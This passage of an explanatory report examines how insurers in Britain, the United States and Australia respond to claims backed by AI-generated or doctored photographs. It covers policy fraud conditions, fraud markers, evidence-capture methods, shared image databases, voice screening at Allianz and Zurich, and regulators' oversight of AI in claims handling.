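American property policies often contain a "concealment or fraud" condition. In the typical wording that Debevoise gives, the entire policy is void if the insured intentionally misrepresents a material fact, makes false statements or commits fraud in connection with a claim. Read literally, this could defeat both the claim with the enlarged dent and the claim with the recreated one. The condition is also broader than section 12, which leaves the policy in force for losses before the fraudulent act.

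Insurers do not always fully enforce these conditions. They have to prove that the deception was intentional and material, not a mistake or an aggressive estimate. A claimant with some genuine loss may also sue for bad faith, and regulators may object if an insurer's controls flag legitimate claims as fraudulent. These risks help explain why American insurers often pay the undisputed part of an inflated claim even though the policy might let them refuse all of it.

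Under section 56 of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984, an insurer can refuse a fraudulent claim, but a court can order it to pay a fair amount if only a minimal part was fraudulent and refusing the rest would be harsh and unfair. A court might order payment to someone who added a fake £20 receipt to a genuine £2,000 claim, but probably not to the driver who turned a £400 repair into a £600 one, because a third of that claim was false.

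AFCA also expects solid proof. In one dispute reported by Insurance News, it was "not comfortably satisfied" that the customer had committed fraud, which requires a knowing or reckless misrepresentation.

### Genuine evidence dismissed as AI

Better fakes also make it easier to doubt real evidence. In September 2026, O'Hanlon's *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* reported that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at a firm that examines claims for insurers, was concerned that genuine footage is being dismissed as AI-generated. No count of such cases seems to exist. An insurer that makes this mistake puts an honest claimant in a difficult position, because a clear video of the accident may be their best evidence.

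Insurance Times quotes a warning that some claimants now make the same accusation against insurers, challenging their digital evidence as AI-created or altered. Higgins similarly tried to blame deepfakes for his recorded phone calls. The proposed answer is a stronger chain of evidence, which in practice means keeping the original file and recording its source and everyone who has handled it.

In court, a party that doubts a document's authenticity also has to say so at the right time. In the hotel case, the owners relied on inspection logs that began in March 2020. Aviva pointed out that the only available template for the logs was a file created on 28 May. The judge still refused to find that the logs were false, because Aviva had never formally challenged their authenticity. An insurer that suspects a photograph was made by AI could lose the argument for the same reason, even if it has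 a good detector.

### What a fraud marker does

A fraud marker is an entry in a shared database recording that an insurer has found a person to have acted fraudulently. The couple in the laptop case did not know they had one until they lost a mortgage because of it. Aioi's policy allows the company to share its findings with other insurers, the police and fraud prevention agencies, and to cancel the customer's other policies with it.

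In each of the three British cases that insurers lost, the ombudsman ordered the insurer to remove the markers from its own and external databases and pay between £200 and £500 in compensation. Intact also had to reinstate the policy and settle the burglary claim with 8% interest, though it could leave out the pendant if the family could not validate it. These sums are small compared with the loss of a mortgage, so the awards alone give an insurer little financial reason to investigate more carefully before it accuses someone. People who accept a wrongful refusal or never discover the marker do not appear in the published decisions.

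### The cost to honest customers

Insurers reply that tolerating false evidence raises premiums for honest customers. In the laptop case, U K Insurance objected that the decision would set a "concerning precedent" for paying fraudulent claims. SAS repeats an estimate, credited to the Insurance Fraud Register, that fraud adds an average of £50 a year to the cost of a consumer policy.

The £50 covers every kind of insurance fraud, and SAS does not explain the calculation. The same passage puts the average fake claim at £84,000, which is hard to believe when the ABI's figures for 2024 give an average of just under £12,000. The general argument is still sound, since premiums are the obvious source of the money paid for invented or exaggerated damage.

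The argument is much weaker for collateral lies. An insurer that pays for a real dent despite a recreated photograph pays only what its premiums were already meant to cover. Honest customers pay for any extra investigation and could pay more if leniency encouraged others to lie. Soyer knew of no evidence that people with valid claims would lie more often if they knew they wouldn't lose the claim for lying.

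## How insurers are changing evidence requirements

Insurers tend to win disputes over false pictures when they have evidence from a source other than the picture. Many of the changes under discussion would have insurers collect that evidence at the start of a claim, before anybody suspects the claimant.

Most accounts of new rules on photographs come from suppliers, lawyers and consultants, who rarely name an insurer that has adopted one. Named insurers have mostly talked about screening and data sharing. Insurers can change their upload forms without announcing it, so published accounts probably understate how many have tightened their requirements.

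| Who | What | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz UK | Clearspeed's voice screening | Announced April 2024 | In use |
| Zurich UK | Clearspeed's voice screening | Not given | In use |
| Aviva | AI tools that flag suspicious claims, overseen by people | Reported 2026 | In use |
| Five of the ten largest US insurers, unnamed | Verisk's shared image database | Reported July 2026 | In use |
| Hiscox and Allianz | Verisk's fraud investigation platform | Not given | Early adopters |
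| Australian general insurers | Shared fraud detection platform | Announced November 2025 | Rolling out in May 2026 |
| Verisk | Deepfake detection for claim images | July 2026 | Announced |
| Insurers in general | In-app photographs, live video, several angles, original files, more visits | 2025–2026 | Recommended |

### Photographs taken during the claim

An ordinary upload form lets the claimant choose a file from the phone's gallery, and the insurer can't see what happened to that file beforehand. Ventavid sells a live capture service in which the claims handler sends the claimant a single-use link by text message, email or WhatsApp. The link opens in the phone's browser, with no app or account, and the claimant records the damage in that session. An insurer's own app can do the same, and Niels van der Laan of Milliman suggested one in an interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers.

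Requiring claimants to take photographs in a live camera session removes the easiest way to submit a reused, edited or generated picture. It doesn't prevent staged losses, and a forged paper invoice looks the same as a genuine one in a live photograph. The session also records when the photograph was taken but not when the damage occurred, so a claimant can still present last year's scratch as new.

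The claimant needs a working camera phone, a data connection and the damaged item. Someone who has thrown away a soaked carpet can't photograph it again. *Combating AI-Generated Media Fraud in Insurance Claims*, by the insurance software supplier Guidewire, recommends checks that don't disadvantage less tech-savvy customers, and a clear way to reach a person who can help.

That second route will attract fraudsters. The invented insurer has 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them fake. If 4% of its honest claimants (3,960 people) can't use live capture, and half of the fakes move to the ordinary upload form, about 11% of the claims there will be fake. This is below the 15% at which the £150 investigations in the earlier example broke even, so the insurer would need a cheaper check, such as a call to the garage. It would also be treating people with old phones as more suspicious than everyone else.

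Some capture tools are sold on speed rather than stronger evidence. *Clarion Claims brings AI damage capture to Australian motor claims* (Libatique, 2026) describes one marketed as shortening the wait between lodging a claim and assessing the damage. Such a tool may tighten evidence requirements as a side effect, but only if it blocks uploads from the phone's gallery.

### Live video and several angles

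Debevoise recommends that adjusters use live video calls to direct the claimant, for example to pan across a damaged door, zoom in on the dent or show a particular feature. The claimant doesn't know what the adjuster will ask to see next, so a convincing fake is much harder to prepare than a single fake photograph. A video that the claimant records and uploads later is weaker evidence, because the claimant chooses the views and has time to edit the footage.

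The main cost is staff time. If a call takes ten minutes and a handler costs £30 an hour, calling all 100,000 claimants would cost £500,000, or £5 each. With 1,000 fakes worth £1,000 apiece, the calls would pay for themselves if they stopped half of them. (These figures are invented, and they leave out missed appointments and the days an honest claimant might wait for a slot.)

Asking for several still photographs costs less and works on older phones. Debevoise suggests taking them from different angles and distances, with a reference object to show scale. Appraisal Engine's *Why Insurance Claim Photo Evidence Is Under New Scrutiny in 2026* advises motorists to photograph the whole vehicle, then each damaged panel, then the details, and to include the odometer and the vehicle identification number (VIN) plate. The VIN plate would help an insurer detect a picture of somebody else's car, as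 in Allianz's Mercedes case, but not a dent digitally added to a picture of the claimant's own. Insurers rely on multiple views to guard against added dents because it is hard to add the same dent to every view, but this will probably become easier as editing tools improve.

### Original files and paper documents

Debevoise also recommends asking for native files, as the camera saved them, or for original documents by post. According to Appraisal Engine, a screenshot is a poor substitute because it is a new file with none of the capture data, and it carries the traces of a second save that forensic software looks for.

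Requests for originals catch careless reuse and some crude edits, but they do little against a claimant who alters the metadata or photographs staged damage. An honest claimant can comply in a few minutes if the original still exists. Someone who received the only picture from a relative through a messaging app may have nothing better to send. Requests for paper receipts have a similar problem, since many shops now email receipts and a printout of a forged email looks like a printout of a real one.

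Insurers could also end up penalising ordinary privacy precautions. Ben Colman, head of the detection company Reality Defender, advises policyholders to send unedited, uncropped pictures (Baluch, 2026, *AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors*). But a parent may crop out a child to protect the child's privacy, so insurers need to accept the cropped version if the original is available on request.

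### Garages, shops and outside records

An insurer can detect a fabricated invoice by calling the garage, however the invoice was made. Aioi Nissay Dowa did this in the dispute over the altered car invoice, and the garage's figure helped decide the case. A call won't expose a dishonest garage, and it reveals little about the damage if the garage never saw the car. Insurers can also check with a seller when the claimant has no smartphone or the item has been thrown away, as long as the seller keeps records.

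Van der Laan's interviewer at the Dutch Association of Insurers noted that motor insurers already have some protection because they often send customers to a particular garage. Van der Laan replied that travel and home insurers sometimes accept a photo or a receipt alone. Baluch reports that claims teams in the United States increasingly compare pictures with earlier inspections, weather records and satellite images, and that clients should expect requests for more detail and possible delays. Steven Craft, an insurance adviser quoted in the same article, encourages clients to film their property, record serial numbers and keep receipts before any loss.

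Records from the start of a policy are useful only if they are accurate. Van der Laan warned of a fraud in which the owner of a badly damaged car makes it look undamaged in a picture, buys comprehensive cover, and claims for the damage later. Better evidence at the claim stage won't help much, because the damage is real and the photographs of it are genuine. An insurer worried about this would need to see the car, or use live capture, when it sells the policy.

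### A return to physical inspection

Debevoise recommends more site visits but names no insurer that has increased them. Visits work against any kind of fake picture, and the claimant needs no technology. An assessor may also notice rust in a dent that is supposed to be new. But visits cost the most per claim, and claimants have to wait for an appointment.

Many organisations reserve deeper checks for claims above a certain value, which leaves smaller ones exposed, according to Vaarhaft, which sells image-checking software. Bajaj Allianz has a similar rule, with a limit of 50,000 rupees for settling claims without a surveyor. An insurer could keep such a limit and still visit a small random share of the claims below it, so that no claimant could be sure of avoiding an inspection.

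This table compares the measures by kind of fake.

| Measure | Generated or edited picture | Reused picture | Staged loss | False invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live capture | Much harder | Much harder | No effect | No effect |
| Live video call | Much harder | Much harder | May raise doubts | No effect |
| Several angles | Somewhat harder | Somewhat harder | Little effect | No effect |
| Original file | Exposes some | Exposes some | No effect | Exposes some |
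| Call to garage or seller | Helps if they saw the item | Helps if they saw the item | Little effect | Stops most |
| Physical inspection | Stops nearly all | Stops most | Exposes some | Checks the price |

### Screening every claim at intake

Putting every claimant through these checks would slow many honest claims. Suppliers therefore propose that software examine everything as it arrives and that insurers ask for more evidence only when something looks wrong. The idea predates the current editing tools. In Insurance Journal (2024), a specialist named Riedman argued for "a sort of dragnet approach" because adjusters can't carefully examine every photo and document for faint traces of tampering.

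Verisk's *The Democratization of Fraud* (2026), a sales paper from July, describes one such system. For each image or document that arrives with a claim, the software can:

- compare the capture date, device and location with the claim details
- look for altered pixels, such as a patch from another picture
- search the open web for the same image
- search photographs from other insurers' claims
- check estimates, invoices and receipts in PDF form for tampering.

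Alerts appear in the insurer's existing claims system, and staff decide what to investigate. The remaining claims can go straight to payment. Vaarhaft proposes an intermediate step, in which policyholders take a new photo when one is disputed. This is a sensible response to a weak warning, because an honest driver can settle the matter in minutes.

In July, Verisk listed deepfake detection as "coming soon" and described its work on generated and partly generated pictures as in progress. This left a large gap in its system, because a new, wholly generated picture of a crushed wing has no earlier copy to match and may contain no pasted patch. Its missing metadata might raise an alert, but many genuine photographs lack metadata too.

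The paper also promotes the software's ability to detect small, "harmless" adjustments that most consumers don't consider fraud. This could be a disadvantage for an insurer. Half of the consumers in Verisk's own survey thought it acceptable to brighten a claim photo, so most alerts about brightness would concern people who had done nothing dishonest.

Scoring every image also increases the number of claims with a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs and its errors are independent, a claim with two photographs has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, and a claim with eight has a 7.7% chance. Photographs from one phone share many features, so the true figure would probably be lower, but an insurer that asks for photographs from more angles should still expect more false alarms.

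Several insurers have said publicly that they use software to pick out suspicious claims. Aviva uses AI tools and analytics, with human oversight, to flag them faster, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M*. Verisk's *Unmasking Fraud*, a press release, names Hiscox and Allianz as early adopters of a platform that checks for manipulation and deepfakes and helps manage investigations. Neither source gives an error rate for the software.

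### Shared image databases

An insurer working alone can search only its own past claims, so someone who sends the same photograph of a damaged roof to two insurers may be paid twice. Verisk addresses this with a shared database. Its paper gives the size as more than 600 million images in one part and more than 660 million in another. Verisk says that participants include five of the ten largest American insurers and that the database is the only one of its kind.

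A bigger database finds more reused pictures, but it also produces more chance matches. Verisk's paper does not explain how its matching works, but the simple 64-bit hash described earlier illustrates the problem. If the bits were random and the threshold were eight, searching 10 million unrelated pictures would wrongly match about one upload in 360, and searching 660 million would wrongly match about one in six. Lowering the threshold to six would reduce the rate for 660 million pictures to about one in 340, but it would miss more altered copies. A system of this size therefore needs a much more selective method.

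A correct match between photographs in two claims can have an innocent explanation. Both drivers in a collision may send the same photograph to different insurers, and a landlord and a tenant may use the same photograph of a flooded flat, the landlord to claim for the floor and the tenant for the furniture. The ombudsman's decision about the reused jewellery receipt shows that an insurer still has to establish intent.

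### The joint effort in Australia

Australian insurers are sharing information about suspected fraud in general, not just fraud involving pictures. In November 2025 the Insurance Council of Australia, the industry's trade body, announced a national platform with two technology companies, Shift Technology and EXL. San Jose (2025), in *ICA to build national insurance fraud detection platform*, reported that development would begin in early 2026 and that the platform would start with motor claims and send investigators alerts in real time. The platform is meant to find patterns across insurers before anyone pays a suspect claim, according to Wood (2026), in *AI fraud arms race forces insurers and brokers on to the front*.

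By May 2026 the system was expanding from motor into pet, travel and home contents insurance. Wood's *Sword of Damocles falls* reported an industry estimate that insurers had found about A$250 million of fraud on their own in the previous year and another A$50 million by working together. Most of that joint work must have come before the new platform, so the A$50 million does not measure the platform's results, but it does suggest that comparing claims between insurers is worthwhile.

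Andrew Gill, who leads the council's anti-fraud work, described the organised criminals as "not particularly sophisticated". They reuse vehicles, injury claims and damage photographs across several insurers. In the combined records for one case that police took up, lightning appeared to have struck a claimant's house 41 times. An image detector would not have helped with that claim, and a single insurer could not have found the total from its own records.

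Wood also reports that Australian insurers detect fraud in about 1% of claims, against about 5% in Britain, and takes this as a sign that much more goes undetected. That may be right, but the gap might also exist because British insurers receive more false claims or count suspected fraud more readily. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reported in October that Australian insurers thought their defences had not kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork.

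### Data protection

Gill argues that insurers had long used Australia's Privacy Act as an excuse for not cooperating, and says the Act "just provides the framework through which we can" share information. He represents the industry, and the Act still limits what insurers can share. San Jose mentions privacy controls on the new platform but doesn't describe them in detail.

Claim photographs can show the inside of a home, a neighbour's number plate or a child in the background. The people in them may have no contract with any insurer, and a policyholder who uploads a picture of a dent may not expect other companies to search it years later. An insurer that joins a shared database should therefore be able to tell customers who can search their pictures and how long the database keeps them, neither of which Verisk's paper covers.

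It is riskier for insurers to share suspicions about photographs than to share the photographs themselves. If a search finds the same photograph in two claims, a handler can look at both. But if one insurer has marked a photograph as suspicious only because a detector gave it a high score, a second insurer may mistake the first one's error for independent evidence. A shared system could reduce this risk by recording the reason for each mark and removing the mark everywhere when an investigation clears the claimant.

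### Voice screening at Allianz and Zurich

Allianz's best-known response to doctored photographs is voice analysis, which doesn't examine the photographs. Allianz UK and its LV= brand adopted Clearspeed's system in 2024, and Auto Express presented it as a way to clamp down on claims with AI-altered evidence. The system asks customers yes-or-no questions during the claim and analyses their voices as they answer. It produces a risk signal that helps staff decide whether to pay or investigate, according to Clearspeed's *Chief claims officer lifts the lid on how Allianz caught £93m*. Allianz and an outside investigation firm follow up the flagged answers.

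In principle, this could expose any kind of fraud, including a staged loss with genuine photographs. In a Clearspeed case study, Allianz UK managers said the system found hard-to-identify opportunistic fraud, sped up payments to genuine customers and discouraged some false claims. The insurer has since become confident enough to extend it to other kinds of claim, such as motor. In another Clearspeed case study, Zurich UK, which uses the system for property, casualty and device claims, also reports faster settlements, more referrals to investigators and a deterrent effect.

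The scientific basis for judging honesty from a voice is disputed. Eriksson and Lacerda (2007), in *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, reviewed two types of voice-based lie or stress detector and found no scientific evidence for the manufacturers' claims. WashU's *Research casts doubt on voice-stress lie detection technology* (2004) cites a trade journal's report that some American insurers were said to be secretly using voice-stress analysis. Neither publication tested Clearspeed's product, which came later.

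Deutsche Bank rejects the comparison and describes Clearspeed as a risk assessment tool that is not meant to detect deception. The distinction matters little to a claimant whose answers lead to an investigation. Under either description, the useful evidence would be the share of flagged claims that turned out to be false and the share of honest customers the tool flagged, but neither case study gives these figures.

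The reported benefits could appear even if the voice analysis did not work. People who believe a machine can detect lies may drop false claims. Settlements would also speed up if the insurer cleared a random 80% of claims immediately, though it would then pay more false claims. An insurer could test the analysis by investigating random samples of flagged and cleared claims without telling the investigators which were which. It should also look for differences in results between groups, since accents, speech impairments and the shock of a recent crash affect how people sound. It should offer customers who can't use a telephone another way to claim.

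### What insurers have measured

Insurance Post's *Chief claims officer lifts the lid on how Allianz caught £93m* reported that Matt Cox, Allianz's chief claims officer, told a conference in January 2026 that voice analytics had helped to create a "hostile environment" for fraudsters without harming customers' experience. Allianz says it detected £93 million of fraud in total in the first half of 2025, in more than 15,800 cases across personal, commercial and specialty insurance, but it has not published how much of this voice screening found. Detected fraud was already rising before Allianz announced its partnership with Clearspeed in 2024. ITIJ's *Allianz partners with voice analytics tool Clearspeed to tackle fraud* reported a 29% increase in fraud prevention at Allianz's personal lines business in 2023.

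Figures for speed are vaguer. Clearspeed reports a "significant uplift" in immediate settlements at Allianz UK but gives no percentage in its account. Verisk promises faster payment of honest claims and supports this with a survey in which claims professionals predicted more spending on technology, more operational strain and higher premiums. Those predictions don't show that any claim was paid sooner. None of these companies reports how many honest claims its checks delayed, or for how long.

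An insurer could measure the effect of a new requirement, such as live capture through a link, by introducing it for a random half of its claimants. Suppose 6% of that half abandon their claims, compared with 2% of the rest. The extra 4% might be fraudsters who gave up or honest people who couldn't make the link work, and the insurer saves money either way. To tell the difference, it would have to phone a sample of those who abandoned their claims and offer them a visit.

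### Rules on AI in claims handling

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. The Insurance Act 2015, as amended, adds a term to every policy requiring the insurer to pay within a reasonable time, which includes a reasonable time to investigate. Most American states have comparable rules against unreasonable delay. Debevoise warns insurers not to overcorrect for AI fraud by significantly slowing legitimate claims.

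Automatic screening can cause unplanned delays. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 5,750 of 100,000 claims, or about 111 a week if the 100,000 arrive over a year. If a storm brings 10,000 extra claims, the detector will flag about 575 of them, which is about five weeks' work for an insurer with just enough investigators for its usual load. About 86% of these claimants would be honest, and some would need urgent roof repairs. An insurer could avoid this by raising the threshold after a storm or by making emergency payments while it investigates.

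American regulators are still working out what to ask about such systems. The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, and 12 of them, including California and Florida, have been testing a set of questions since March 2026. NAIC (2026) minutes show that some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a guide from the law firm Foley, lists the four parts of the question set: how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of high-risk systems, and the data behind its models.

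Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that regulators expected ten insurers to take part in the pilot and that trade groups strongly criticized it. According to NAIC minutes, the pilot was due to run until September, followed by two rounds of public comment, with the aim of adopting a final version at the association's autumn meeting. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) advised heads of claims departments to prepare for the questions. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association later widened the pilot to include machine learning. Image detectors and fraud scores commonly use machine learning, so the change could bring more of them into the examinations.

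At the association's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, argued that the strictest controls should apply to systems that make important decisions on their own, such as routing and paying claims. Imsirovic said these systems were mostly in early pilots. Insurers' most consistent answer about oversight was that a human was in the loop, but Imsirovic had seen little documentation of it. Imsirovic suggested asking for an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. For image screening, an insurer could keep a log of the warnings that its handlers overruled. If handlers never overrule a detector with a known false alarm rate, they are probably approving its results without checking them.

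Imsirovic also recommended that insurers find out when a supplier changes its software and test the effect. This advice suits image detectors, which suppliers have to retrain often. If many insurers use the same detector, one bad update could flag honest customers at all of them in the same week.

California's insurance department has asked insurers how they use and oversee AI, including tools from outside suppliers, with answers due by 30 December 2026. It has also scheduled a public workshop for 15 December on human oversight, fairness and insurers' responsibility for their suppliers' technology, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the results to decide whether consumers need further safeguards.
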